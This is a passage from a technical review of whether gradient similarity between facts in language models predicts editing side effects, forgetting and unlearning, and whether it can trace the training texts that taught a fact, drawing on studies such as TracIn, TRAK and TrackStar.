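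The negations and translations show that gradient similarity is different from similarity in meaning. A statement and its negation have similar gradients and change together, even though they contradict each other. A statement and its translation express the same fact, but their gradients are nearly at right angles, and editing one barely changes the other. In both cases GradSim matches what happened after the edit, which is evidence that it tracks which statements change together.

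It is much weaker evidence about shared weights. The repeated wording and answer could explain the high GradSim, as with the negated facts that Chang and colleagues tested. The translated answers consist of different tokens, which would lower the cosine, and even a cosine near zero does not rule out shared weights. Finding out whether Baichuan keeps a separate copy of each fact for each language would require switching off the components that the English answer needs and checking whether the model still gives the Chinese answer.

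### Damage to neighboring facts

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, counted damaged facts directly. They used five editing methods to make edits from RippleEdits in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each edit, they listed neighboring facts that should change with it and neighboring facts that should not. After the edit, the model gave the correct new answer for an average of 62.5 percent of the facts that should change. Of the facts that should not change, 64.7 percent went from right to wrong.

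They then used the gradient cosine as a proxy for what they call pre-trained entanglement, the tendency of two facts to change together because of how the model learned them. They calculated the cosine before the edit, from the log-probabilities of the old answers, using only the weights of the layer to be edited. For each edit, they averaged the cosine over each list of neighbors, then sorted the edits into low, medium and high thirds.

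For most of the five methods, edits with a higher average cosine spread more successfully to the facts that should change. The average cosine was less strongly linked to damage to the facts that should stay the same. Qin and colleagues found roughly the same asymmetry, and this result extends it to another model and three more editing methods. Because the cosine is averaged over each edit's neighbors, the result applies to whole edits and can't show which neighbor is at risk.

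Damage increased when the preserved facts' keys (their input activations at the edited layer) were close to the edited fact's key. It was most clearly linked to how tightly the preserved keys clustered together. Desired changes spread best when keys were a moderate distance apart. Huang and colleagues suggest that very close keys become a problem when the neighboring facts need different new answers.

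The researchers describe all these patterns as correlations because they did not manipulate the neighborhoods. Their own editing method uses distances between keys and leaves out the gradient cosine because it depends on the layer, the training objective and the editing method. The new method improved every measure of spread and preservation on RippleEdits by at least 7 percent over the best earlier score, but since it doesn't use gradient similarity, this result is not evidence for or against GradSim.

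### Forecasting what a model will forget

Ordinary fine-tuning follows gradients, so the first-order formula applies to it more directly than to ROME. A negative dot product between two examples' gradients should therefore indicate a risk that training on one will make the model forget the other.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, corrected a model's mistakes one at a time and recorded which earlier training examples it then got wrong. In one case, correcting FLAN-T5's answer to an exam question about research methods also changed its answer about whether two questions on losing weight were duplicates.

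The raw scores show how this happened. On the exam question, the correction lowered the scores of "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78, which made no difference there because neither token was a serious candidate. On the questions about weight loss, the same two scores fell by only 0.26 and 0.40, but "duplicates" had been ahead by just 0.07, so "not" overtook it. A person reading the two examples would have had no reason to expect a connection, and the model would have kept its answer if the lead had been slightly larger.

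Jin and Ren forecast such cases from the similarity of the two examples' final internal vectors. If only the output layer is trained, the neural tangent kernel contains only this similarity, so the forecast is a first-order one. They compared this method with a baseline that picks the examples that past corrections had often made the model forget, and with a similarity measure trained on past cases of forgetting. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of forecasts that were right with the share of forgotten examples that were forecast.

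| Forecast based on | BART0, output layer trained | BART0, all weights trained | FLAN-T5 Large, output layer trained | FLAN-T5 Large, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the example was forgotten before | 62.96 | 55.75 | 59.95 | 48.43 |
| Similarity of final vectors | 69.57 | 43.26 | 68.37 | 12.74 |
| Trained similarity measure | 79.32 | 67.19 | 67.81 | 51.51 |

The first-order forecast beat the baseline when only the output layer was trained, but fell well below it when all the weights were trained. Every layer contributes to the kernel when all the weights are trained, so the forecast failed because it uses only the last layer's contribution. Jin and Ren did not test the dot product of the full gradients, which they thought would take too much computation and be no easier to interpret.

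*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) tested whether gradient similarity predicts what a model forgets. The study fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo separately on 85 tasks and measured how much worse it became at predicting about 140,000 passages from its original training data. The dot product between the task's gradient and the passage's gradient had a correlation of only 0.06 with forgetting. Using this dot product to choose which passages to retrain the model on worked no better than choosing them at random.

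Jin and Ren also multiplied each passage's gradient by the actual weight change from fine-tuning. The correlation was −0.003. Because this calculation uses the actual weight change, a wrong prediction of that change can't explain the failure. The remaining possible explanations are the linear approximation, which may not hold over 1,000 training steps, and noise from the random projection they used to compress the gradients.

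The product of two numbers, one for how fragile each passage is and one for how much harm each task does, explains more than half of the variation in forgetting. To a large extent, then, the model forgot the same passages whatever it was learning, and measuring the similarity between each passage and each task does little to explain this pattern.

### Evidence that conflicting gradients cause forgetting

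*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports much more favorable results. The researchers gave five Qwen and LLaMA models questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks, trained each model on the questions it got wrong, and checked which of the others it then forgot. For each question a model had mastered, they calculated the dot product between that question's gradient and the gradient of the training set. Among the questions with a negative dot product, they compared the most negative third with the third closest to zero.

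The most negative third showed more forgetting in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, forgetting was 48.9 percent, compared with 1.4 percent. The gap was smallest for the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA on medical questions, at 12.6 percent compared with 11.1 percent.

However, these groups also differ in gradient length. A question that the model only just answers correctly tends to have a long gradient, which makes its dot product larger in magnitude, and a smaller change to the model can make its answer wrong. Some of the gap could therefore reflect how close each answer already was to being wrong. Comparing cosines, which ignore gradient length, would help separate this from the effect of gradient similarity. Yang and colleagues also compared the extremes of one part of the range, whereas the OLMo study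 calculated a correlation over all its pairs, most of which may have had dot products too small to matter.

To go beyond a correlation, Yang and colleagues split the gradient dot product into the contribution of each weight. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, 47.7 percent of the weights made positive contributions adding up to 692, and 52.3 percent made negative contributions adding up to −1,851, for a total of −1,159. They then froze the weights with negative contributions and trained only the rest. The model learned 168 new questions and forgot none of the old ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning taught it the same number but made it forget 188.

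This is the best evidence so far that conflicting gradients cause forgetting rather than just accompany it, although the same questions were used to choose the frozen weights and to measure forgetting. It does not show where any facts are stored. At every weight with a nonzero contribution, the two gradients either agree or conflict in sign, and two unrelated gradients would also agree on about half of their entries. We would therefore expect a nearly even split whether or not the old and new knowledge were related.

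### How far a forecast reaches

A first-order forecast can be almost perfect for a small change and still fail to predict forgetting. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, show both in the same models. They tracked 64 facts at a time while training models on something else. In one version of the experiment, the model already knew the 64 facts, which were true, and was trained on 256 false statements about other subjects. For each fact they measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. The model forgets the fact when the margin falls below zero.

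Researchers nudged the weights along a few directions taken from the facts' gradients, and used the results to predict how new combinations of nudges would change each margin. Across six models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was at least 0.974. They based five predictions about forgetting on this method, and all five failed on new data.

How far the weights move explains much of the contradiction. The smallest model forgets a typical fact only after its weights have moved by about 1.4, but the largest nudge Su and Zhang had checked was 0.08. Even the random variation in 40 steps of training adds up to about 0.77, nearly ten times the checked distance. These figures are for plain gradient descent. With Adam, the effect of a nudge stopped growing in proportion to its size after about ten steps.

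Su and Zhang did find a group of facts that were safe from forgetting. They did a trial training run, repeating parts of it with small nudges to measure how much each fact's response changed along the way. From this they calculated a limit on how far the changing response could shift the margin, and compared that limit with the margin's distance from zero. None of the 1,436 facts whose limit was smaller than this distance were forgotten in any later run. Only 31 percent of the facts met this condition, though, and most of the others survived too. The check takes about as much compute as 38 ordinary training runs of 40 steps. A gradient cosine takes far less, but it is computed at a single moment and doesn't measure the margin or how the response will change.

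### Side effects of unlearning

Unlearning often works by running gradient descent in reverse, so by the same reasoning, removing one fact should weaken others with similar gradients. In *UIPE* (2025), researchers taught a model a set of target facts and some related knowledge, then made it unlearn only the targets. The related knowledge also faded, which they attribute to the part of the weight change that lies along that knowledge's gradient. *Confess What You Know* (2026) uses a similar one-step calculation to study side effects, but only to predict which sets of examples will get worse and in what order, not how the whole process will unfold.

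How closely two texts are related in a model may depend more on their wording than on their subject. A model that has unlearned some material can recover it when trained on harmless text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared harmless texts on the same topic as the lost material with harmless texts that had the same sentence structure. The texts with the same structure brought back more of the material. They also had a clearly higher gradient cosine with it, for all three unlearning methods tested. Gradient similarity therefore predicted recovery well, though it followed sentence structure more closely than topic. The similarity of the model's internal vectors showed the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't show which measure is the better predictor.

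## Does gradient similarity find the training text that taught a fact?

Researchers also use gradients to look for the training texts that taught a model a fact. They compare the fact's gradient with each training text's gradient and treat the most similar texts as the source. This is another check on what gradient similarity measures, because if it reflects shared factual content, the most similar texts should state the fact.

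### Influence functions and TracIn

The direct way to find out whether a text mattered is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for every text would take far too much computation, so an influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the technique from statistics.

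Suppose training has found the weights θ̂ that minimize the average loss over n examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. At the new minimum, the slope of the average loss plus ε times the slope of z's loss must be zero. The slope of the average loss was zero at θ̂, and after a small shift Δ it is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian matrix of the average loss. So HΔ + εg_z ≈ 0, where g_z is z's gradient, and the weights shift by

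Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g_z

The loss on a test example changes by its own gradient times this shift:

change in test loss ≈ −ε g_testᵀH⁻¹g_z

The influence function is this change per unit of ε. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n.

A model with one weight shows how close the estimate can be. Suppose the training examples are ten numbers that average 5, and the loss on each is half its squared distance from the weight. The best weight is then 5, and H is 1. If one of the numbers is 14, its gradient is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula predicts that removing it shifts the weight by −9/10, to 4.1. The actual new weight is 4, the average of the other nine numbers.

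The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, which meets these conditions, Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the results of removing training images and retraining. Large language models do not meet these conditions, and their Hessians are too big to invert, so researchers approximate H or leave it out. Without H, the formula reduces to a gradient dot product.

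Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by following the training run itself. Each time the model trains on a text, the loss on the fact changes slightly, and the text's contribution is the sum of these changes. By the first-order formula, each change is about the step size times the gradient dot product. Most training runs save only occasional copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so the practical version of the method, TracIn, adds up the dot products at those:

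TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(θᵢ, z) · ∇L(θᵢ, z′)

Here z is the training text, z′ is the fact, and θᵢ and ηᵢ are the weights and step size at checkpoint i. Suppose the dot product of the text's gradient and the fact's gradient is 6 at the first checkpoint, 2 at the second and 0.1 at the third, when the model already predicts the fact well. If the step size is 0.1 at every checkpoint, the text's TracIn score is 0.81. The last checkpoint contributes only 0.01, so using the finished model alone would miss nearly all of the text's effect.

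The two methods also treat repeated information differently. If a hundred pages contain the same information, removing one changes almost nothing, so its influence is close to zero. TracIn instead credits each page for the steps in which the model trained on it. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the underlying difference: influence functions vary the training set, while TracIn keeps it fixed and follows the weights over time.

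GradSim compares two facts in one trained model, whereas influence functions and TracIn compare a fact with a training text to trace where a prediction came from. The two kinds of comparison can give different results. Learning two facts from the same page doesn't guarantee that a model will use the same weights to recall them, and it may also share weights between facts it learned from unrelated pages.

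### Word matching against gradients

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built the first benchmark for fact tracing. They fine-tuned a language model, mT5, on sentences from Wikipedia and selected facts that it could state only after this training. They presumed that the model learned each fact from the training sentences that express it. The resulting dataset, FTRACE-TREX, has about 1.56 million training examples and 31,000 test questions. A second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, uses invented entities such as "entity-4", which is also written as "IV-entity" so that the question and the source often use different words.

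Calculating gradients for every training example required too much computation, so each method ranked a smaller set of candidates. For each question, the set contained all the sentences that state the fact, the 100 best matches from BM25, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 random examples of any kind. BM25 is a standard search formula that does not use the language model. It ranks texts by the words they share with a question and gives rare words more weight.

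The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first text that states the fact, averaged over all questions. If that text ranks second for one question and fourth for another, the score is (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 0.375. Akyürek and colleagues multiply the score by 100.

| Method | Real facts, fine-tuned model | Real facts, pretrained model | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
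| BM25 (no model needed) | 77.55 | 77.55 | 87.69 |
| TracIn | 48.56 | 62.38 | 100.00 |
| Similarity of internal vectors | 64.29 | 60.59 | 99.58 |

The paper's version of TracIn uses the cosine of the gradients at each checkpoint instead of their dot product, which makes it close to GradSim summed over three checkpoints. On real facts it did clearly worse than word matching, even though the small candidate set could only have raised its score. It also did better with checkpoints from before the fine-tuning than with checkpoints from during it, which is odd for a method meant to trace learning, because the model could not yet answer these questions. The score may have depended more on how similar the texts were than on their role in training.

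TracIn scored perfectly on invented facts. Using invented facts removes two of its handicaps at once: the wording no longer helps BM25 as much, and the model cannot have known the facts beforehand. Prior knowledge would have left TracIn with small, uninformative gradients (saturation). The experiment therefore can't separate these two explanations for TracIn's success. It is also weak evidence for gradients in particular, since internal vectors scored nearly as well.

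Later work confirmed that wording matters. *FASTTRACK* (2024) found that BM25 gets much worse when the questions are paraphrased. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaced names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, which broke the word overlap. Across three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the gradient cosine then scored 0.836 to 0.970 and BM25 scored 0.683 to 0.826. For the largest model, though, internal vectors came within 0.005 of the gradient cosine.

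### Texts that state a fact and texts that influence it

Retrieval scores show whether a method finds the texts that taught a fact only if the model learned the fact from texts that state it. *TRAK* (2023) tested this by removing texts and retraining. Its method, also called TRAK, compresses the gradients and corrects them for curvature. On FTRACE-TREX, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42, compared with 0.77 for BM25. But when the researchers removed the texts that TRAK ranked highest and fine-tuned a small model again, accuracy on the facts fell by 34 percent. Removing the texts that BM25 ranked highest reduced it by 10 percent, and removing the sentences labeled as stating the facts reduced it by only 12 percent.

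Label errors could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. The paper therefore separates fact tracing, which looks for a text that supports an answer, from behavior tracing, which looks for the texts that caused the model to give that answer. Without access to the model, a search engine can do fact tracing but not behavior tracing.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues made the same comparison in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), using an 8-billion-parameter model they trained on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages. Their method, TrackStar, calculates a gradient for every text and question, divides each entry by its typical size and compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. It then scales down the directions that many questions share, such as those from the question template, and takes the cosine between the text and question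 gradients.

They first searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of 5,415 facts. On average, only 2.5 of the sentences state each fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one step on a retrieved text and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this gain over the top ten texts for each fact. Then they repeated the search over all of C4, using another language model to judge which passages state the fact.

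| Texts chosen by | Mean reciprocal rank, Wikipedia sentences | Gain in probability (percentage points) | Mean reciprocal rank, C4 | Gain in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko (a text-embedding model) | 0.620 | 0.31 | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 | 0.338 | 2.11 |
| Labels: sentences known to state the fact | | 0.52 | | |

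TrackStar was much worse than word matching at finding texts that state a fact. But one training step on the texts it retrieved raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as a step on the texts found by word matching. It also raised the probability more than a step on sentences known to state the fact.

This second result follows partly from the test's design. The gain from one small step depends mainly on the gradient dot product, so a method that ranks texts by gradient similarity selects for almost exactly what the test measures. The test also measures what a text would do to the finished model, which may differ from what it did during training. A page that taught the model a fact early on may have little effect once the model knows it. The retraining experiment with TRAK doesn't have this problem and supports the same conclusion, but it used a much smaller model and only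 50 questions at a time.

### How a text can help without stating the fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues examined the texts TrackStar retrieved from C4. For facts whose subject and object appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40 percent of the top ten texts stated the fact. About another 40 percent matched at least part of the subject's or object's name. Across all facts, 62 percent of the retrieved texts contained at least part of the answer.

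Some of these texts probably make the answer more likely in general. A model trained on many occurrences of "English" will tend to answer any question about a language with it. When asked for the language of "Présent", the model wrongly answered "English", and one of the top texts was a website notice that repeated "only available in English and All Languages".

A person's name can also hint at the answer. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top text was about a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California. The model may have associated the first name with Ethiopia and guessed the capital. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top text gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which doesn't state the answer but is good evidence for it.

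A text can also teach the form of a relation. *TRAK* gives the example of a model that learns to call a person from Korea "Korean" by reading that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. Other retrieved texts are irrelevant. For a query about the city where Cadillac was founded, TrackStar's top result was a page about a gaming podcast.

The Paris and Rome example already showed the simplest of these effects, a shared answer. High gradient similarity between a text and a fact, or between two facts, can therefore correctly predict that the two will change together even when they share no factual content. A similar name or a familiar relation could also produce a high GradSim.

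### Do influence and content converge?

This gap may be limited to weak models. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that TrackStar's top texts stated the fact more often when the model was larger or had trained longer. They suggest that more capable models rely more on texts that contain the facts.

The model's errors fit this explanation. When the researchers traced wrong answers, only 7.1 percent of the retrieved texts supported the answer, and many of those "wrong" answers were acceptable alternatives. Most of the texts matched only part of a name or answer, as we would expect if the model was guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 32.4 percent of the full set of questions correctly and the smallest model 16.3 percent, so part of the convergence may occur because larger models have fewer facts to guess.

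The convergence was far from complete even for the largest model, where the texts TrackStar retrieved still raised the probability of the answer more than the sentences known to state it did. It is unknown whether the gap would close in the far stronger models of 2026, because the comparison requires full access to a model's weights and training data.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia abstracts and had it write sentences about a given subject. One training step on the top ten texts found by BM25, a word-matching method, changed the probability of the sentence by 57.0 percent on average. Texts found by TrackStar, a gradient method, changed it by 8.9 percent, about the same as random texts (8.8 percent). The test counts decreases in probability as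 well as increases, and whole sentences share more words with their sources than one-word answers do. The researchers also left out TrackStar's correction for features that the questions have in common. Still, the result shows that a gradient method can do worse than word matching even at predicting influence.

### Removing the evidence during pretraining

Recent studies have looked for the sources of facts by changing the pretraining data. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2, whose training data and checkpoints are public. They identified facts that the model first learned at a particular checkpoint and went back to the previous one. They then replaced every document between the two checkpoints that mentioned both the fact's subject and its object, and repeated that stretch of training.

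The model learned fewer of the facts, but its accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points higher than if it had always guessed the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the object stopped the learning completely, but those were 17 to 44 percent of the documents. Some of the missing evidence may have come from earlier training data, which the researchers did not change, or from chains of documents that connect the subject and object through a third entity.

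*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for facts in Persian. The model still answered many questions correctly after sentences containing both the subject and the object were removed. One measure of recall fell to the level of the English base model, from 30.1 to 24.4 percent, only when every sentence containing the subject was removed. Removing a similar amount of other text made almost no difference.

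These results make it hard to say what a perfect tracing method should find. If a model can learn a fact from scattered mentions of its subject and object, there may be no single text that taught it.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of removal with gradient methods. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact. For less common names, they also removed the sentences that mentioned only one half. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points from 18.8 percent in one collection of texts, and by 3.2 points from 20.5 percent in another. The removal sometimes helped. With "Warsaw" gone, for example, the model could choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

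They then took the facts that only the unfiltered model had learned, and checked whether gradient methods could find the removed evidence. At best, 35 percent of the top ten texts in the first collection and 26 percent in the second mentioned both the subject and the object. In a closer look at one method on Wikipedia, 66 percent mentioned only one of them and 19 percent mentioned both. Plain gradient similarity did worst of the three methods tested. (The paper calls it GradSim, but it compares facts with training texts and is not the measure of Qin and colleagues.)

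The percentages are low partly because the definition of success was strict. The researchers had removed some sentences that mentioned only one half of a fact. These sentences may have helped the model learn the fact, but finding one did not count as a hit. The methods could therefore be better at finding text that helped the model learn a fact than the scores suggest, while still being poor at finding statements of the fact.

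### Where fact tracing stands

*NanoKnow* (2026) describes locating the source of a model's knowledge as "an open research question". Different methods do best on different benchmarks, and the benchmarks differ in so many ways that it's hard to see why. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, therefore changed one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew exactly which documents were the source.

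When only one document taught each fact, TRAK found about 90 percent of the sources. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10 percent. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions reduced its success rate to almost zero. BM25 performed well in every case because the invented names were distinctive.

Part of the problem was how the methods score a document. Only a few words in each document carry the evidence, and averaging over all its tokens buries them. The usual loss, −log p, makes this worse, because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident. Yu and colleagues replaced it with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients are related by

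∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

When the model predicts a token with probability 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss is only 1 percent as large as the gradient of the token's log-odds, compared with 50 percent at a probability of 0.5. So once the model has learned a fact, the token that states it can contribute almost nothing to the document's gradient.

In one test with 50 documents per fact and irrelevant documents mixed in, the plain gradient dot product found 1 percent of the sources. With the new loss and only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document, it found all of them. The new loss also helped with real facts. Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked texts from FTRACE-TREX and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 40 percent when they ranked the texts with the new loss, and by 8 percent when they used TRAK. The original TRAK experiment had reported a 34 percent drop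 on the same benchmark, so these results depend heavily on how researchers implement the method.

The correction matters much less for comparisons between two facts. It doesn't change the GradSim of two one-token answers, and only changes the relative weights of the tokens in a longer text. The same is true of the choice between probability and log-probability.

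## Which layers should be compared?

The choice of layers can greatly change the gradient cosine of two facts, and researchers have chosen differently. Huang and colleagues used only the layer they were about to edit, while Chang, Mucsányi and Oh used the last transformer block and the output layer. Qin and colleagues defined GradSim over the model's weights without singling out a layer.

### Long gradients drown out short ones

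Write g₁(l) and g₂(l) for the parts of two facts' gradients that belong to layer l, and |g| for the length of g. The dot product of the whole gradients is the sum of the layers' dot products. Dividing by both total lengths gives

cos(g₁, g₂) = Σₗ cₗ cos(g₁(l), g₂(l)), where cₗ = |g₁(l)| |g₂(l)| / (|g₁| |g₂|)

The whole-model cosine is therefore a weighted average of the layers' cosines, with more weight on layers with longer gradients. Suppose the two facts' gradients each have length 10 in layer 1, with a cosine of 0.05, and length 2 in layer 2, with a cosine of 0.8. The layers' dot products are 10 × 10 × 0.05 = 5 and 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 3.2. Each whole gradient has length √(10² + 2²) = √104, so the whole-model cosine is 8.2/104, or about 0.08. Layer 2 gets only 4 percent of the weight, so its strong similarity barely shows in the whole-model cosine.

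The coefficients cₗ add up to 1 only if both facts divide their gradient length among the layers in the same proportions. If one fact has gradient lengths of 10 and 2 in two layers and the other has 2 and 10, the coefficients add up to 40/104, or about 0.38. The whole-model cosine can't exceed that sum, even if the two gradients point in exactly the same direction within each layer. A low value may mean only that the two facts have their longest gradients in different layers.

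This weighting is correct for plain gradient descent on all the weights, because the layers with the longest gradients also move the most. But a ROME edit changes only one matrix, so to first order its effect on another fact depends only on that fact's gradient with respect to that matrix. If the edit is in layer 2 of the example, the relevant cosine is 0.8, ten times the whole-model value. This is a good reason to compare gradients at the weights an edit will change when predicting its effects. The formula gives no reason to prefer one layer when asking whether two facts share weights, which is a question about the whole model.

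### The case for word embeddings

Researchers who trace predictions to training texts have often used only the last layer, to save computation. Yeh and colleagues argued that this was the wrong layer. They trained a small convolutional network to sort news articles by topic and, for each layer, calculated the average cosine similarity between the gradients of pairs of test articles. They also used each layer's gradients to find the training articles that most helped a prediction, then removed those articles and retrained the network. If a layer identifies the right articles, removing them should lower the network's prediction for the correct topic.

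| Layer | Average gradient cosine | Cancellation ratio | Change in prediction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | +0.012 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 |

Gradients from different articles were more alike in the later layers, and gradients in those layers were much worse at finding the articles that mattered. Yeh and colleagues think the later layers contain logic that most examples share, whereas the early layers respond to what is particular to each example. The first column also shows why a cosine should be compared with a baseline. In this network, a cosine of 0.2 between two articles is ordinary in the last layer but would be unusually high in the first.

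The researchers blamed the poor results on what they call the cancellation effect. Different training examples can push a weight in opposite directions, so that it hardly moves even though each example has a large gradient there. Their cancellation ratio for a group of weights W divides the total length of all the pushes by the distance the weights actually moved:

C(W) = Σₜ ηₜ Σᵢ |∇L(xᵢ, Wₜ)| / Σₜ |Wₜ₊₁ − Wₜ|

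t indexes checkpoints, i indexes training examples, and ηₜ is the step size. If one example pushes a weight up by 3 and another pushes it down by 2.9, the changes total 5.9 in size but the weight moves by only 0.1, so the ratio is 59. Such a weight adds large numbers to every influence score, although training barely changed it.

The network's biases, constants added to a layer's output, made up 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the embeddings, but their gradients had a greater total length than those of all the other weights. Leaving out the biases improved the scores. Removing the most helpful articles then lowered the prediction by an average of 0.065 instead of 0.036.

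Yeh and colleagues therefore recommended the word embeddings. A text has a gradient only for the embeddings of words it contains, so the dot product of two texts is a sum over their shared words. This sum still depends on context, because backpropagation passes through all the later layers before reaching the embeddings. For example, the gradients for "not" had a similarity of 0.34 between "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", but only −0.05 when the second text used "not only". On three text classification tasks with BERT models, their embedding method did 4 to 10 times better than last-layer methods in the removal test.

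However, they note that their finding about the last layer may not hold for models that generate text, and language models answer factual questions by generating text. Embedding gradients also give extra weight to shared wording, so they provide almost nothing to compare between a fact and its translation, which may share almost no tokens.

Akyürek and colleagues tried TracIn with many subsets of mT5's layers on their fact-tracing benchmark, and the embedding layer alone did best. This seems to independently support Yeh and colleagues, though shared words could explain some of it, because the sentences that state a fact in this benchmark also tend to share words with the question. When Akyürek and colleagues compared internal vectors instead of gradients, the output of the embedding layer also did best, which they took as a sign that these methods rely heavily on similar vocabulary. They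 argued that embedding gradients also include context, but comparing layers doesn't show how much of the gradients' success comes from context and how much from shared words.

They also avoided the problem in the two-layer example by calculating a separate cosine for each weight matrix and adding these up, so matrices with long gradients didn't count more than those with short ones. In the example, weighting the layers equally would give an average of 0.43 instead of 0.08. Two papers could therefore use the same layers and gradients and still report very different similarities if they combined the layers differently.

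### A larger test of the cancellation effect

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested the recommendation on four larger models. They used eight language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, and flipped 20 percent of the training labels. They fine-tuned each model on this data, scored every training example by its influence on a validation set, removed the 30 percent with the lowest scores and trained again. Scores computed from a good layer should be low for mislabeled examples, so this removal should improve accuracy.

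Cancellation was lowest in the embeddings, as Yeh and colleagues had found. But across models and groups of layers, the correlation between cancellation and accuracy after filtering was only −0.3 to 0.3. Vitel and Chhabra also argue mathematically that weights with high cancellation can improve influence scores. Suppose a mislabeled example has a gradient of 3 at some weight and a correctly labeled one has −3. These gradients cancel completely, but multiplying each by a validation example's gradient of −1 gives −3 and 3, so the weight still separates the two examples.

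The same reasoning applies to facts. Training on the capital of France and training on the capital of Italy can push the same output weights in opposite directions, as in the Paris and Rome example. Ignoring weights with high cancellation could therefore exclude exactly the weights where training on different facts conflicts.

The table shows Vitel and Chhabra's results when they scored examples by gradient cosine, the measure closest to GradSim. Each number is a win rate, the share of matched comparisons in which filtering with those layers gave higher accuracy than filtering with others. The classification head is the final layer, which produces the label.

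| Layers | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| First quarter of attention layers | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Third quarter | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Last quarter | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Classification head | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The head did worst in every model, which agrees with Yeh and colleagues. Early and middle attention layers usually did best in the three newer models, while later ones did better in RoBERTa. The embeddings were nearly the best for Mistral and nearly the worst for Qwen. They were the best for RoBERTa when gradients were compared by dot product instead of cosine. The comparison may underestimate the embeddings, because Vitel and Chhabra kept them fixed during fine-tuning. They could still calculate gradients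 for the embeddings, but the mislabeled examples never changed these weights.

Llama was the main exception. In the main comparison, no combination of layers and method beat removing 30 percent of the examples at random. The researchers later found two settings that did, using the cosine in one type of module in the eighth and ninth layers. But they had picked these modules for being the best at detecting the mislabeled examples in this model, so the result needs a test on new data.

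### Combining the layers

Scores from early, middle and late layers correlated only weakly with each other, so summing over all layers can obscure information from some of them. For the gradient dot product in Mistral, Vitel and Chhabra report that accuracy with all layers was within 1.1 percentage points of accuracy with the classification head alone on each of the eight tasks. The first eight attention layers alone gave an accuracy 2.0 to 8.3 points higher than all layers. The likely reason is that the head had the longest gradients and dominated the sum, as layer 1 did in the example.

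Weighting every layer equally did not solve the problem. Averaging separate cosines over all of Mistral's layers gave a win rate of 0.28 against the full range of methods, compared with 0.48 for the first eight layers. Equal weighting stops long gradients from dominating, but it also gives uninformative layers as much weight as informative ones.

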